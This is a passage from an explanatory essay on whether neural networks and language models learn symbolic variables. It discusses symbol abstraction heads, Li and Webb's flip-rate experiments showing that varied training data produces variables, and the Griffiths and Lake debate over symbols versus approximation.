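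The variables aren't perfectly abstract either, because the outputs of the early and middle heads still carried traces of the particular words. In an earlier version of the paper, Yang and colleagues say that the model more likely approximates the three-stage process than carries it out exactly. They suggest this might explain why language models, like people, reason better about some subjects than others when the logic is the same.

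### How varied training data produces variables

Small models can learn such patterns too. *Emergence of symbolic abstraction heads for in-context learning in large language models* (2025) reports that a two-layer model learned an abstract template and could continue it. In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) trained small models from scratch on the ABA and ABB patterns to find out what makes the variables appear. Each input had one complete example before the unfinished one.

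They first compute the average activity at the example's last word for each pattern. When the network processes an ABA example, they subtract the ABA average at that position and add the ABB average. The "flip rate" is how often the network then gives the answer that ABB would require. For the comparisons in the table, they measured it as soon as a network's accuracy on the task reached 95%, except where training ended without good accuracy on new examples.

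| What varied | Flip rate with less variety | Flip rate with more variety |
|---|---|---|
| Training examples | Near 0% with 200 | 100% with 100,000 |
| Words in the vocabulary | 0% with 50 | Close to 100% with 500 |
| Patterns, with 100 words | 5% with 2 | 95% with 10 |
| Words limited to one role | Near 0% if all were | 98% if none were |

The networks with 200 examples memorised them, so their low flip rate isn't surprising. The networks with 100 words and two patterns could complete new examples, yet their flip rate was only 5%, so they had found some other way to solve the task. Their flip rate rose sharply if training continued long after they had mastered the task.

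The last row of the table led Li and Webb to test networks outside the training range. Suppose "lamp" is always an A during training. The network can then learn that "lamp" at the end of an example means "repeat the first word", without comparing any words. Li and Webb reversed the roles, so that words which had always been A were now always B. Networks with a vocabulary of 100 had near-perfect accuracy on ordinary tests, but they failed the reversed test when every word had only one role in training. Networks with larger vocabularies passed it, probably because a general rule is easier to learn than the individual roles of thousands of words.

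Li and Webb found similar results with a second task, in which a network is given "Alice friendly Bob tall Bob" and must output "tall". Jiahai Feng and Jacob Steinhardt had earlier found that language models solve such problems with "binding IDs". The model adds one pattern of activity to both "Alice" and "friendly" and another to both "Bob" and "tall", then selects the description whose pattern matches that of the person in question. Unlike a tensor product, this needs no extra units, because each word already has its own place in the network. When each word could be only a name or only a description, the flip rate fell from 100% to 44%.

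The type of network mattered much less than the data. Li and Webb removed features of the transformer that seemed useful for handling symbols, and the flip rate stayed at 90% or above. When they replaced the transformer with a plain network without attention, training took about twice as long, but the flip rate was also 100%.

This could mean that any network will develop variables if its data are varied enough, or that the flip rate is an easy test. The flip rate shows that a network represents the pattern separately from the words, but a plain network could do that with a single switch between "repeat the first word" and "repeat the second". Li and Webb say they don't know how the plain network does it. The input also gave every word its own slot, so no network had to learn to keep positions apart.

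Their transformers also did not reproduce the whole process that Yang and colleagues describe. The transformers developed symbol abstraction heads but no symbolic induction or retrieval heads. Instead, the later layers gradually rotated the activity until the right word was in position to become the output.

The variables in these transformers pass the identity and causal role tests. They also come closer than ART categories to passing the combination test, because one variable can take many values. They refer only to places within a particular pattern or program. They are hard to read from the network's activity alone, and identifying them required pairs of prompts that differed in a single respect.

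### Whether these networks have learned symbols

Fodor and Pylyshyn treated systematic behaviour as evidence of symbols in the mind. Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025) argue in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* that this inference no longer works, because networks without built-in symbols now show much the same behaviour. The paper covers three kinds of behaviour that people once took as signs of symbols.

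Neural networks can combine familiar ideas in new ways. Language models can write a proof in the style of Shakespeare that there are infinitely many primes, and image generators can draw a teddy bear on a skateboard in Times Square. Networks can also produce new structures. About 67% of the sentences GPT-2 wrote had a grammatical structure that appeared nowhere in its training data. Finally, networks can learn from a few examples after "meta-learning", in which they practise on many small learning problems and so learn how to generalise.

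The argument doesn't require networks to be perfect. Spelling mistakes or a change of tone can still change a language model's answer in ways that look piecemeal. But people also make mistakes with long sentences and let their beliefs affect whether they judge an argument valid. Griffiths and his co-authors say that networks trained by meta-learning match the variety of people's answers better than purely symbolic models do.

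Griffiths and colleagues base their own proposal on a distinction from the vision scientist David Marr. A theory can describe the problem a system solves, or the steps and representations the system uses to solve it. Logic and grammar might be excellent descriptions of the problems that people and language models face, while the mechanism inside only approximates them. On their view, a claim that the mechanism itself is symbolic needs evidence beyond good performance. They call for harder behavioural tests and for research into the mechanisms.

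GPT-2 writes grammatical sentences with new structures, but Yang's group found no robust symbol abstraction heads in it. This only suggests that a network can write grammatically without abstract symbols, because GPT-2 also did badly on the ABA task and may have other machinery for grammar.

The opposing reading is that networks behave as if they had symbols because they have learned to implement them. Yang and colleagues see their results as support for the old claim that some form of symbol processing is necessary for these abilities, though it doesn't have to be innate. In the first version of their paper, they suggested that networks can acquire the abilities by developing symbol processing. In the later version, they say that networks can do so "only" in this way. The two readings are closer than they look. Taylor Webb is an author of both this paper and *Whither symbols*, by Griffiths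 and his colleagues, which explicitly allows that networks might turn out to implement symbolic systems.

The claim that networks can generalize only if they have something like variables is too strong. Li and Webb's networks with 100 words and two patterns could complete new examples almost perfectly, though their flip rate was 5%. A different set of networks, trained on words that each appeared in only one role, failed the reversed test. Their failure fits a narrower claim, that networks may need something like variables when the clues they learned to rely on no longer hold.

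The assignment network is the strongest case for implementation. Its parts correspond to names, values and steps along a chain, and swapping them has the effects we would expect if the network were running a symbolic program. But a description of that program would be correct about the network's outputs and only partly correct about how it produces them, because many of the answers come from the first-line shortcut, which the description would leave out. For large language models, the evidence covers a few simple tasks, and the mechanisms can be brittle. Griffiths and his co-authors mention one that identifies who receives something in a sentence but fails when the sentence structure changes slightly.

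If these networks do implement symbols, Fodor and McLaughlin could say they were right all along. But they also objected that nothing about a network explains why it is systematic, and Li and Webb's experiments offer a possible explanation, which lies mostly in the data. The networks learned to separate words from roles when any word could take any role, but often didn't when each word kept to one role. A child who sees Anna push Ben and later sees Ben push Anna might learn to separate people from roles for the same reason. It is uncertain whether children get enough variety for this, because they learn from roughly 10 to 100 million words, while large language models learn from trillions.
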